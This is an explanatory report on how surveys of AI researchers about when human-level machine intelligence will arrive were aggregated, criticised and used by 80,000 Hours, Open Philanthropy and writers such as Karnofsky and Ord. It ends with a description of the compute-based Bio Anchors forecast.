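# How surveys of AI researchers on timelines were used in career advice, grantmaking and strategy

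## The surveys and the decisions they informed

In a survey of AI timelines, people who publish research on artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will be able to do most or all human work. Academics and research groups have run such surveys since about 2012, and career advisers, philanthropic funders and writers on strategy have used the results. A student choosing a degree or a foundation choosing what to fund must decide before anyone knows when advanced AI will arrive, even though the better choice depends partly on that date. The survey estimates at least came from people close to the technology, most of whom had no particular stake in the debate about its dangers.

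Many of these users belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money or time, or to the overlapping field of AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that advises people on which problems to work on in their careers, has quoted forecast dates from the surveys in its pages on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is among the largest funders of AI safety work. In 2016 it checked its own estimate of when AI would arrive against the surveys. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, compared the surveys with other kinds of forecast in a series of essays in 2021. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, cited the 2016 survey in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival.

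### Where a date enters the decision

Effective altruists compare problems through what they call cause prioritization: ranking them by how much good an extra dollar or an extra year of work would do. The usual method splits that quantity into three factors. Importance is the good that would come from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more dollar represents, which is large when few people already work on the problem. Multiplying the three makes the intermediate units cancel:

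good per extra dollar = (good ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % more effort) × (% more effort ÷ extra dollar)

The arrival date bears most directly on importance. A rough estimate of how much AI risk matters needs the chance that advanced AI arrives within the period under consideration, the chance that things then go very badly, and the size of the loss. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported estimates of the first two from a survey of 2,778 researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outdo people at every task by 2047. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% if such machines are eventually built. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 2.5% that the machines arrive by 2047 and lead to such an outcome. This is crude, since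 it multiplies group averages from different questions and treats the danger as the same whenever AI arrives. Halving the chance of arrival by 2047 would halve the result to 1.25%, which is still very high for a catastrophe of that size, so AI risk could stay on a funder's list even if the date moved by decades.

Decisions about how fast to spend are more sensitive to when advanced AI will arrive. A foundation that wants to influence how advanced AI turns out has to spend before it arrives. If the foundation pays out its money in equal annual instalments over 40 years and AI arrives in year 18, 22 of the 40 instalments, or 55% of the money, come too late. But spending everything at once would mean choosing grants when the foundation knows least and the field has few people able to use the money well.

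For an individual, the date determines which career steps can be finished in time to be useful. A doctorate takes five or six years, and reaching a senior post in government or research can take fifteen. A student who began a six-year doctorate in autumn 2023 would finish in 2029. The survey from that autumn gave a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive by 2027, so on those figures the chance that it would arrive before the student finished was somewhat above 10%. The chance that it would arrive during a fifteen-year climb to seniority was a good deal higher. Both decisions depend on the early-arrival probability, which is the chance that the milestone arrives within the period the decision covers. Newspapers usually quote the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, so a planner has to look further into the results to find the early-arrival probability.

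### How researchers' answers become a date

Few people have a full probability distribution over future years in mind, so the designers of these surveys ask for a few points on it. In the "fixed-probabilities" framing, respondents give the number of years until the chance of a milestone being reached is 10%, 50% and 90%. In the "fixed-years" framing, they give the chance that it will be reached within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of their respondents to each framing and kept each person on the same one throughout.

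Either way, each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set of three. This is a curve with two adjustable parameters that starts from zero on the day of the survey and can stretch a long way into the future. Writing F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on for the probability that each of *n* respondents gives to arrival within *t* years, the aggregate is their plain average:

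F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

The 50% year, which this report calls the survey median, is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5, and the 10% year is the year in which it reaches 0.1.

On the researchers' own figures, the milestone is equally likely to arrive before or after the median year. This does not mean that they predict it for that year, or that half of the respondents expect it by then. If half of a group were certain the milestone would come within 20 years and the other half were certain it would take more than 60, the aggregate would reach 50% by year 20 and stay there until year 60, although nobody in the group would put the chance at 50%. The lower end of the curve is ambiguous in the same way. A 10% chance within four years can mean that every respondent thinks there is a small chance, or that one in ten feels sure. Real answers fall somewhere between these extremes,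 but Grace and colleagues found very wide disagreement among individuals. Surveying more people in 2023 gave a more precise estimate of the average opinion but did not reduce that disagreement.

The two framings also give different dates. In 2023, the answers of respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the 50% year 17 years away, at about 2040. The answers of those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, at about 2057. The published 2047 gives the framings equal weight. Grace and colleagues had seen the same pattern in earlier editions of the survey and do not know which framing is more accurate. A planner might therefore treat 2047 as the middle of a range about 17 years wide, even before considering how well researchers forecast.

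The analysis of survey responses adds some uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting a curve to each response and combining the curves involve judgement calls. The 50% year from the 2022 survey moved from 2059 in the original release to 2060 in the 2023 paper because the team had changed its code and cleaned the data better. That difference is much smaller than the gap between framings, but it explains why two careful writers can quote different figures for the same survey.

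### The surveys and their milestones

Nearly all the figures that these advisers and funders used come from six surveys. In the oldest, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), an online posting of a chapter first published in 2016, reports the results. One group, the TOP100, consisted of the hundred most-cited authors in AI. It was small, but its members were selected by citations and not by interest in the question, unlike, for example, the people who attended a conference on human-level AI.

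The main series began in 2016, when Katja Grace and four co-authors surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a companion paper from the same fieldwork. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, led by Grace, repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. It wrote up the latest edition in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives that edition's forecast years and sample.

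| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Response rate | Milestone | 10% year | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, TOP100 group | 2012–13 | 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | AI does most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2024 | 2050 |
| Grace and co-authors | 2016 | 352 NeurIPS and ICML authors | 21% | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2025 | 2061 |
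| Zhang and colleagues | Autumn 2019 | 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors (whole survey) | 17% | Machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | – | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | 738 NeurIPS and ICML authors | 17% | As in 2016 | 2029 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | As in 2016 | 2027 | 2047 |
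| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six venues | 10% | As in 2016 | – | 2042 |

The dashes mark where Zhang and colleagues' headline result and Portfolio's account of the 2024 edition do not include a 10% year. The TOP100 row also uses a simpler method than the AI Impacts rows, since Müller and Bostrom took the median answer to each question instead of averaging fitted curves.

The surveys define their milestones differently, so the dates in the last column are not all directly comparable. All the surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or something close to it. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as matching a typical human at most professions, while Grace and her co-authors define it as beating human workers on both quality and cost, without human help, at every task. The second standard is much harder to meet, so the move from 2050 to 2061 between the first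 two rows is not evidence that researchers had become more doubtful about AI. Zhang and colleagues' definition falls between the two, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded or altered many of the questions. Only the four surveys in the 2016 series can be cleanly compared over time.

Under the AI Impacts definition, respondents must also consider whether machines *could* do the work, not whether anyone uses them for it, and ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. For the question on HLMI, they must also assume that science continues without major disruption, so their forecasts exclude the delay that a war or a long ban on AI research would cause.

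Funders often care about a different milestone. Open Philanthropy planned around transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. HLMI is defined by what machines can do rather than by their effects on the world, so the two could arrive at different times. Transformative AI could come first if AI transforms the economy while people are still better at many tasks, or later if businesses are slow to adopt what the machines can do. Anyone who used an HLMI date as a date for transformative AI was assuming that the two would arrive together, usually without saying so.

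The choice of question matters even within a single survey. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI and others about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, and the 10% years were 2027 and 2037. The gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains it. The full-automation question followed several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about concrete cases may have made people more cautious. Some may also have had adoption in mind despite the instructions. Other editions found a similar gap. In 2016 the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation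 was 100 years, while the aggregate for HLMI was 45, and in the 2024 edition the two 50% years were 2098 and 2042. The advisers, funders and writers in this report nearly always used the HLMI figure.

### Who answered

AI Impacts tried to reach ordinary researchers, not only those with strong views about AI's future. It wrote individually to every author it could find from its chosen venues and paid people to take part. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to answer criticisms of the method, adds that on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so people did not drop out in large numbers when they reached the stranger ones.

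Response rates fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in the 2024 edition, though Grace and colleagues cite an analysis in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect a rate of about 10%. A low rate skews the results if the people who replied think differently from those who did not, and the known imbalances could make the dates either too late or too early. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were about 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so their underrepresentation probably made the aggregate date slightly too late. According to Portfolio's account of the 2024 edition, staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented as well, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. These staff may well expect faster progress than academics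 do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys like these may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, which would make the dates too early. None of these biases looks large enough to explain the fall from 2060 to 2047 in one year. Widening the pool from two venues to six does not seem to explain it either, since Grace and colleagues checked for an effect and found nothing notable.

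The technology, or at least the public's view of it, had changed between the two surveys. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, and rival companies had released their own chatbots. The same review describes this sensitivity as a strength of repeated surveys, because asking similar questions at intervals shows how experts revise their views after a major event. It also means that a date forecast in a survey becomes outdated quickly when the field is changing fast.

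### The lag between fieldwork and publication

The date of a survey matters as much as its forecasts to anyone planning from them, and the delay before publication has varied widely. AI Impacts published its 2022 results that August, within weeks of collecting them. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates the next survey to October 2023, and the paper followed in January 2024. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 and published their forecasts in 2022. The answers from December 2024 were published 21 months later, in September 2026; Grace still described them as "coming soon" in the FAQ of October 2025.

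A delay of a year or two would have done little harm at first. Between 2016 and 2022 the 50% year moved only from 2061 to 2060, so a funder with an old figure had roughly the current one. It then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after that. A foundation drawing up a budget in the summer of 2026 would have found 2047 as the newest HLMI date in the series. That date came from answers almost three years old, and a more recent set of answers, which gave an earlier date, was still unpublished.

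The delay before publication adds to the problem. When the respondents answered in December 2024, 2042 was about 18 years away, but it was 16 years away by the time the result was public. They had also answered before companies released the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, which might have led them to move the date again, in either direction. A planner who needed a figure in the meantime had to guess at the revision or use a source that updates more often.

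## The case for using surveys as a minimum test

A survey that is too old or imprecise to predict when advanced AI will arrive may still be good enough to show whether early arrival is worth planning for. A planner can set a threshold in advance, such as a 10% chance within 20 years, and check whether researchers' estimates meet it. If they do, the planner treats early arrival as too likely to ignore and looks to other evidence for more precise estimates. If the estimates are far lower, the planner has a reason to spend the money elsewhere. The median matters little for this test, because researchers could give a 10% chance of arrival by 2030 whether they gave a 50% chance by 2045 or by 2070.

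Open Philanthropy argued along these lines in 2016, when it was deciding how much priority to give AI. In an earlier investigation, it had cited surveys in which many researchers gave a substantial probability to HLMI within 10 to 40 years. Its staff now considered how much weight to give those surveys.

### Choosing a survey

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy and updated his review three times between April and July 2016. He began by suggesting that a machine count as HLMI if it could match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. A machine that did this at 1,000 times a worker's wage would meet his definition but not the AI Impacts one. Few forecasters were this specific, so Muehlhauser thought it was unclear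 how to combine their forecasts, which might have been about radically different things.

He set aside nearly every existing survey for one of three reasons. Some had polled mostly people who were not AI scientists, and others had polled mainly researchers or enthusiasts whose special interest was HLMI. In the rest, the organisers had no objective rule for choosing participants and had polled, for example, whoever attended a particular conference or whomever the economist Robin Hanson happened to ask. Only Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 group avoided all three problems. Its members had given these dates:

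| Chance of HLMI | Median answer | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The means are later than the medians because some respondents gave very distant years, and nobody could offset them with a year before the survey.

Muehlhauser concluded from these figures only that experts did not agree that HLMI was at least a century away. Beyond that, he thought people knew "very little" about HLMI timelines. His own 70% confidence interval ran from about 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable. He wanted someone to repeat the TOP100 survey every three to five years with a better response rate and perhaps 300 scientists. He also suggested a Delphi exercise, in which experts see one another's estimates and reasons and then revise their own.

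### What the survey added to Karnofsky's estimate

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, drew on the review to argue that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) was at least 10%. He was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more. Without the 10% figure, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but he would not have ranked it so highly.

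To get from the TOP100 answers to this claim, Karnofsky needed to connect two milestones. His detailed definition of transformative AI had three branches, and a system had to satisfy only one. It could do all the work of the scientists behind a technology as important as those of the industrial revolution. It could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of all wages, at roughly human cost. Or it could be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that was powerful enough to cause a similar upheaval. HLMI would probably satisfy the branch about jobs, while an AI could transform science and still be useless at most other work. Transformative AI was therefore the easier milestone of the two, and if every HLMI also counts as transformative AI,

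P(transformative AI by 2036) ≥ P(HLMI by 2036).

The TOP100 group's median and mean 10% years are both before 2036, so the right-hand side is at least 10%, and therefore the left-hand side is too. This step is not quite certain, because Müller and Bostrom set no limit on what the machine could cost, and Karnofsky claimed only that HLMI would "likely" qualify.

He gave much more weight to many long conversations in which three technical advisers had talked him through recent progress in AI. They were Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were early-career machine learning researchers and friends he had met through effective altruism and GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. They were compiling a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced in machines.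 Three more early-career researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices.

As Karnofsky understood their work, the list of problems was not obviously long, many of them might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Recent results suggested that one general method, deep learning, could make progress on many problems at once. In the ImageNet image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Karnofsky wrote that the group's subjective views, taken together, pointed to a chance of 10% or more within 20 years.

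The survey supported this estimate in two smaller ways. Karnofsky used it to answer prominent sceptics such as Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky preferred to judge expert opinion from surveys rather than from a few short public remarks. The survey also helped him answer the objection that such an extreme development needs extraordinary evidence. The TOP100 group's 90% year fell well within the next 200 years by either average, so the dispute was mostly about timing, and the industrial revolution had already shown that changes on this scale can happen.

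Most importantly, the surveys could have given Karnofsky a reason to lower his estimate. He wrote that he would be thinking about the issue "quite differently" if they had pointed to a much later 10% date. He listed this as a secondary consideration, after what the advisers had told him, and he did not believe that the surveys and hardware trends would justify his claim by themselves. He had reached his estimate mainly by other means, and the favourable survey results let him keep it.

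### His reservations about the dates

Karnofsky had major reservations about all the surveys, including the one he used. They do not all push the date the same way.

| Reservation | How it would affect the answers | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents answer off the cuff | They do not model the key factors or break the question into parts | Unclear |
| Enthusiasts are more willing to take part | The sample is unusually hopeful about the technology | Too early |
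| Respondents overlook the field's growth | They extend past progress forward, although far more people and money have since arrived | Too late |
| Respondents misjudge fields they do not know | They assume that a slower field will advance as fast as their own | Too early |
| Respondents overlook other approaches | A problem that defeats their methods may be easy for someone else's | Too late |
| Averages count every approach equally | People working on the most promising approach have no more say than anyone else | Too late |

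Karnofsky considered the off-the-cuff answers the most serious problem, and they partly explain some of the others. Someone who spends a minute on the question has little time to consider whether the field is growing. It had grown quickly by 2016. Google, Facebook and Baidu had all built large AI laboratories since 2010, and OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion. The TOP100 respondents answered in 2012 and 2013, before much of this growth. However, Müller and Bostrom chose the group by citations, which limits the bias towards enthusiasts but does not remove it, because 71 of the 100 did not reply.

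An average can hide the views of the best-informed researchers. Suppose two researchers in ten work on the approach that will succeed and put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 40%, while the other eight put it at 2%. The average is 9.6%, although the best-informed researchers think the chance is about four times as high. But nobody knows beforehand which two to listen to, and most researchers probably think well of their own approach.

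Karnofsky judged the surveys' problems significant enough to "seriously undermine" reliance on them. Some of these problems push the date earlier and others push it later, but he did not try to estimate the size of each one, so we can't assume they cancel out.

### The argument in career advice and popular writing

80,000 Hours used expert opinion in a similar way at about the same time, at first without figures. In *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), it told readers that many experts saw a significant chance of superintelligence, meaning machines that surpass human abilities, at some point in the century. That was a reason to take an interest in the problem, but a student could learn little from it about how soon to start, because the chance was spread over the remaining 84 years.

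The following year's profile of the problem, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (Wiblin, 2017), was more specific, citing the TOP100 survey's median dates of 2024 and 2050 and its response rate. Wiblin also used the surveys to answer the objection that it was too early to work on AI safety because current research might be obsolete by the time anyone built human-level AI. He wrote that the surveys showed a chance of "perhaps around 10%" that such AI would arrive in 10 to 20 years, so it was worth starting now in case it did. This is a loose reading of the median answer, 2024, which was only seven years away. The mean answer, 2034, was 17 years away and falls within his range.

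Wiblin also compared work on AI risk to fire insurance, which people buy without being sure that their house will burn down. Society was spending very little on this insurance. He put global spending on the problem at $9 million for 2017 and the number of people working on it at under 100. Someone who gives up another career to do this work makes a bigger personal sacrifice, so they have more reason than society to care whether the 10% figure is right.

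Even so, the profile's case did not depend on AI arriving early. Wiblin estimated the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence at between 1% and 10% over the next 100 years, and the problem's score of 15 out of 16 for scale was based on that estimate. He also argued that research could be worth starting even if human-level AI were at least 50 years away, because the necessary insights might have to come one after another. If the surveys had given a much later date for a 10% chance of human-level AI, his argument for urgency would have been weaker, but AI could have stayed near the top of the list.

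Ord drew a similar inference in *The Precipice* from the 2016 survey's estimates of a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. He told readers to treat these figures as a sign of what experts found plausible, not as a measure of when AI of this kind would arrive. The survey was a better basis for a minimum test than the one Karnofsky had used because it had about twelve times as many respondents and used a harder milestone. Its 10% date still fell well within Karnofsky's 20 years.

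In August 2022, 80,000 Hours published a new and much longer profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton 2022), for readers who were mostly new to effective altruism. In its summary of the profile, the organisation forecast substantial progress "in the next few decades", perhaps to the point where machines outperform people at many or all tasks, and estimated that about 300 people were working directly on the existential risks. In a comment on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, Hilton said he read the NeurIPS surveys as giving roughly a 1 in 4 chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2036. Karnofsky had put it at about 20% a year earlier, in *Where AI forecasting stands today*, on his blog Cold Takes. Both figures are at least double the 10% minimum, over only 14 or 15 years.

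### A claim about changing opinion

Hilton made that comment while defending a sentence in another of his articles, a career review of software engineering for 80,000 Hours. The sentence said that many experts "now" thought it reasonably likely that current machine learning methods could produce transformative AI. A commenter who had reviewed the draft objected that "now" implied the share of experts was rising, and that the article gave no evidence for this. The commenter said that a senior person at Anthropic had insisted on keeping the sentence, and that it had stayed in without a source.

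Hilton, who wrote the review, replied that the NeurIPS surveys were the closest available data but had gaps. HLMI and transformative AI might not be the same thing, and a respondent who expected HLMI soon might not expect it to come from existing methods. He conceded that survey data alone could hardly show that views had changed, since he knew of none from before 2016. He had also relied on his impression that people had not previously expected machine learning to lead to HLMI, and on what researchers in the field told him about their colleagues' views. He acknowledged that those conversations risked selection bias and said he should probably have explained all this in a footnote.

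The surveys do not show that a growing number of experts think early arrival possible. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the dates researchers gave in 2019 and in 2016. The year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving had still barely moved by the 2022 survey. Researchers could have changed their minds about methods without changing their dates, for example by swapping one expected route for another, but the HLMI question did not ask about methods. A planner can use a single survey to check whether many experts think early arrival possible, but needs at least two surveys with the same question to show that their number is growing.

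Another commenter noticed the same stability and contrasted it with the effective altruism community, whose members seemed to expect AI much sooner than they had seven years earlier. Hilton answered that the surveys were too imprecise for the contrast to mean much. To illustrate the uncertainty, he put a margin of 10 years and 10 percentage points around the results, which gave a 10% to 30% chance of transformative AI by some year between 2026 and 2046. Many of the community's forecasts fit within that range. But at its pessimistic end, the chance is 10% by 2046, which is 24 years after the survey, so the results would narrowly fail a minimum test of 10% within 20 years.

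### Whether a weak survey can support a minimum

Hilton's margins lead to the main objection to this argument, which is that a survey supports the claim that a probability is *at least* 10% only if its errors are small or mostly lower the estimate. Several of Karnofsky's reservations concern errors that would raise it. If biases could make the survey's figure three times too high or too low, an answer of 10% is compatible with a true probability of anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and the safe minimum is 3%.

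The TOP100 survey was also too small to place a 10% date precisely. With a standard deviation of 33 years among 29 people, the mean has a standard error of about six years (33 ÷ √29). The mean 10% year was 2034, only two years before Karnofsky's cut-off, so another 29 people from the same population might easily have given a mean after it. The median, 2024, was 12 years before the cut-off, but only about 15 people gave that year or an earlier one. If everyone who didn't respond would have given a later year, those 15 would be a small minority of the hundred.

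A much larger problem came from the gap between HLMI and full automation of labour. In an AI Impacts analysis that Hilton quoted, respondents in the fixed-years framing gave a median chance of arrival within 20 years of 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. The first answer just meets Karnofsky's minimum, and the second misses it by a factor of a thousand. The second is hard to believe, since many of the respondents' colleagues expected full automation within decades, but anyone who relies on the first has to explain why it deserves more trust. By 2023 the problem was less severe. The combined forecast gave full automation a 10% chance of arriving within 14 years, so both milestones met the minimum. The comparison needs some caution, because the 2023 figure averages all respondents' probability curves, and a confident minority can raise an average much more than a median.

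Muehlhauser worried instead that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years. Less than 10 seems too soon when nobody can see how to build it, and more than 50 seems overconfident. From a chart of past predictions, he estimated that the median forecast had moved about a year later each year. If researchers answer like this, a survey will usually produce an early 10% date whether or not AI is close.

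That would make passing the test weak evidence, though failing it would still be informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surveys give a 10% year within the next 20 years in 90% of cases where early arrival is a serious possibility, and in 70% of cases where it is not. A planner who starts at even odds should move to 56% after a pass and to 25% after a fail:

pass: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

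fail: 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%

This asymmetry fits how Karnofsky used the TOP100 survey. He took little encouragement from its 10% date but would have taken a much later date seriously.

However, a planner can avoid a failure by choosing the right survey. AI Impacts describes an informal survey by Hanson, one of those Muehlhauser rejected, which asked experts how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At 10% every 20 years, reaching human level would take 200 years. That survey would have failed the test badly, but it had the advantage of asking people about progress they had seen for themselves. The 200-year figure assumes a constant pace, though only one of the six people who commented on acceleration had noticed any. Muehlhauser's rules do not look designed to produce an early date, since they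 also excluded surveys of HLMI enthusiasts. Even so, the surveys agreed less than the TOP100 figures alone suggest.

Critics of the 10% figure also pointed to AI's history of false alarms. Muehlhauser dated the peak of the hype to between 1956 and 1973 and found that few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term prospect after that. Even in the earliest survey, which the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, the median answer was 50 years, according to AI Impacts, which is more cautious than the field's reputation would suggest. Karnofsky accepted that researchers are probably too enthusiastic about their own field, and he discounted their forecasts somewhat, but he did not think the record justified dismissing them.

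### Pascal's Mugging

Without a reliable survey, the argument for a minimum can start to resemble one that Karnofsky himself had criticised. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises an astronomically large reward for a small payment. The victim pays because he cannot prove that the reward is too unlikely to justify paying. A funder might similarly reason that, because so much is at stake and nobody can prove advanced AI is far off, it must spend money on the problem.

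Karnofsky agreed that being unable to show that a probability is very low does not make it reasonably high. But he replied that his 10% came from an investigation that could have turned out differently. The advisers might have found a longer and more varied list of open problems, or given lower odds, and the survey results might have suggested a much later date. He could also distinguish 10% from lower probabilities in comparable cases. He gave a 5% chance or less to stem-cell meat becoming competitive with ordinary meat within 20 years, and to a highly effective broad-spectrum cancer pill reaching the market. He thought it would take at least another six to twelve months of work, or new information, to bring his estimate for AI below 10%.

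This answers the charge that Karnofsky had merely failed to rule AI out. It is a weaker defence of the 10% figure, because the most important evidence came from private conversations with a few young researchers, three of them his friends. Enthusiasm for AI could have biased them at least as much as it biased the survey respondents. Karnofsky acknowledged that they were not a representative group and did not expect outsiders to be persuaded. He had also discussed his conclusions with a significant number of other researchers and saw few signs that his view was clearly unreasonable, but these conversations were confidential and often short. The TOP100 survey was therefore among the few pieces of evidence from outside his circle that a reader could check. A reader who does not trust the young researchers still has a survey that failed to rule out early arrival, which is enough to justify looking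 further into AI but not to establish a 10% chance.

Even a reliable minimum would settle only some of a funder's decisions. A chance of at least 10% within 20 years can justify hiring staff and making the first grants. A foundation can't use it to decide whether to spend most of its money in the next decade or keep most of it for the 2050s, because a true chance of 10% and one of 60% would both pass the test. To choose, it needs to know how the probability is spread across the years. Open Philanthropy produced a series of technical reports over the next few years to estimate this itself.

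## The case for trusting compute models over survey medians

Open Philanthropy's reports based their forecasts on a calculation instead of researchers' opinions. A compute model estimates how much computation a developer would need to train an advanced AI system and when somebody could afford to buy that much. People who preferred these models to surveys doubted that AI researchers had thought hard about the question or were the right people to ask. They also wanted a forecast whose assumptions critics could inspect and correct one at a time.

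In his 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky still thought, as he had in 2016, that AI researchers answered surveys without thinking very hard. He would have objected to relying only on them in any case, and compared this to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. Such companies have "part of the picture", since they know their own technology well, but forecasting is a different activity from building things. Forecasting transformative AI requires comparing AI models with brains, extrapolating the cost of training the models and judging how fast an economy can grow, and no job or credential covers all of this. Karnofsky thought the work was more like building an election forecast than doing academic political science.

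The comparison with energy companies works better as a criticism of surveys than as a defence of compute models. Climate forecasters can check their models against more than a century of temperature records, but there is no earlier case of transformative AI to test a compute model against. Karnofsky also agreed with sceptics that the people discussing these forecasts were a small, homogeneous and insular group.

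He replied that a written model would help outsiders find the mistakes. When he and his colleagues first took their ideas to AI researchers and economists, they could not state them precisely enough for anyone to refute. Once they had written the reports, they could commission outside reviews, and some reviewers disagreed on significant points. Survey answers are much harder to criticize. A respondent who answers 2050 need not give reasons, so nobody can tell whether they misjudged the price of computer chips or the difficulty of the problem.

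### How Bio Anchors produces a date

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, built the most influential of these models in a 2020 report usually called Bio Anchors. In AXRP's 2021 podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said she counted AI as transformative if it made economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then grow about 32% a year instead of 3%, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

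Scott Alexander explains the calculation in *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, where a FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. The brain has about 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, and if each fires about once a second and does about one FLOP each time, the total is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, in the middle of his range. Cotra assumed engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution and set the requirement for a human-level AI at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

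That is the computation needed to run the system, and training it takes far more. A system of this size would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with about 10¹¹ in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Cotra used the relationship between size and training in earlier projects to estimate that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP or more, depending on the "horizon", the time a system must wait to learn whether it has done well. The horizon is about a second for guessing the next word of a text and might be years for running a company.

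She did not know which horizon an advanced AI would need, so she included three. She also added three estimates that start from biology in other ways:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
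| Long horizon | The same, feedback within years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Human lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animals with neurons, ever | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Genome | Treats the human genome as the parameters | 10³³ | 10% |

The weights, which add up to 90%, were Cotra's own judgement. The estimates themselves span 17 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

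Cotra then estimated how three trends would make training affordable. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years. She also expected the largest budget for a single training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and to double every two years after that. The date for each anchor is the year in which

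FLOP needed in 2020 ÷ gain from better algorithms = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

The table below is an arithmetic illustration for the 10³³ anchor, using 2.5 years for both halving times:

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed | 2.5 × 10³² | 6.3 × 10³¹ | 3.9 × 10³⁰ |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
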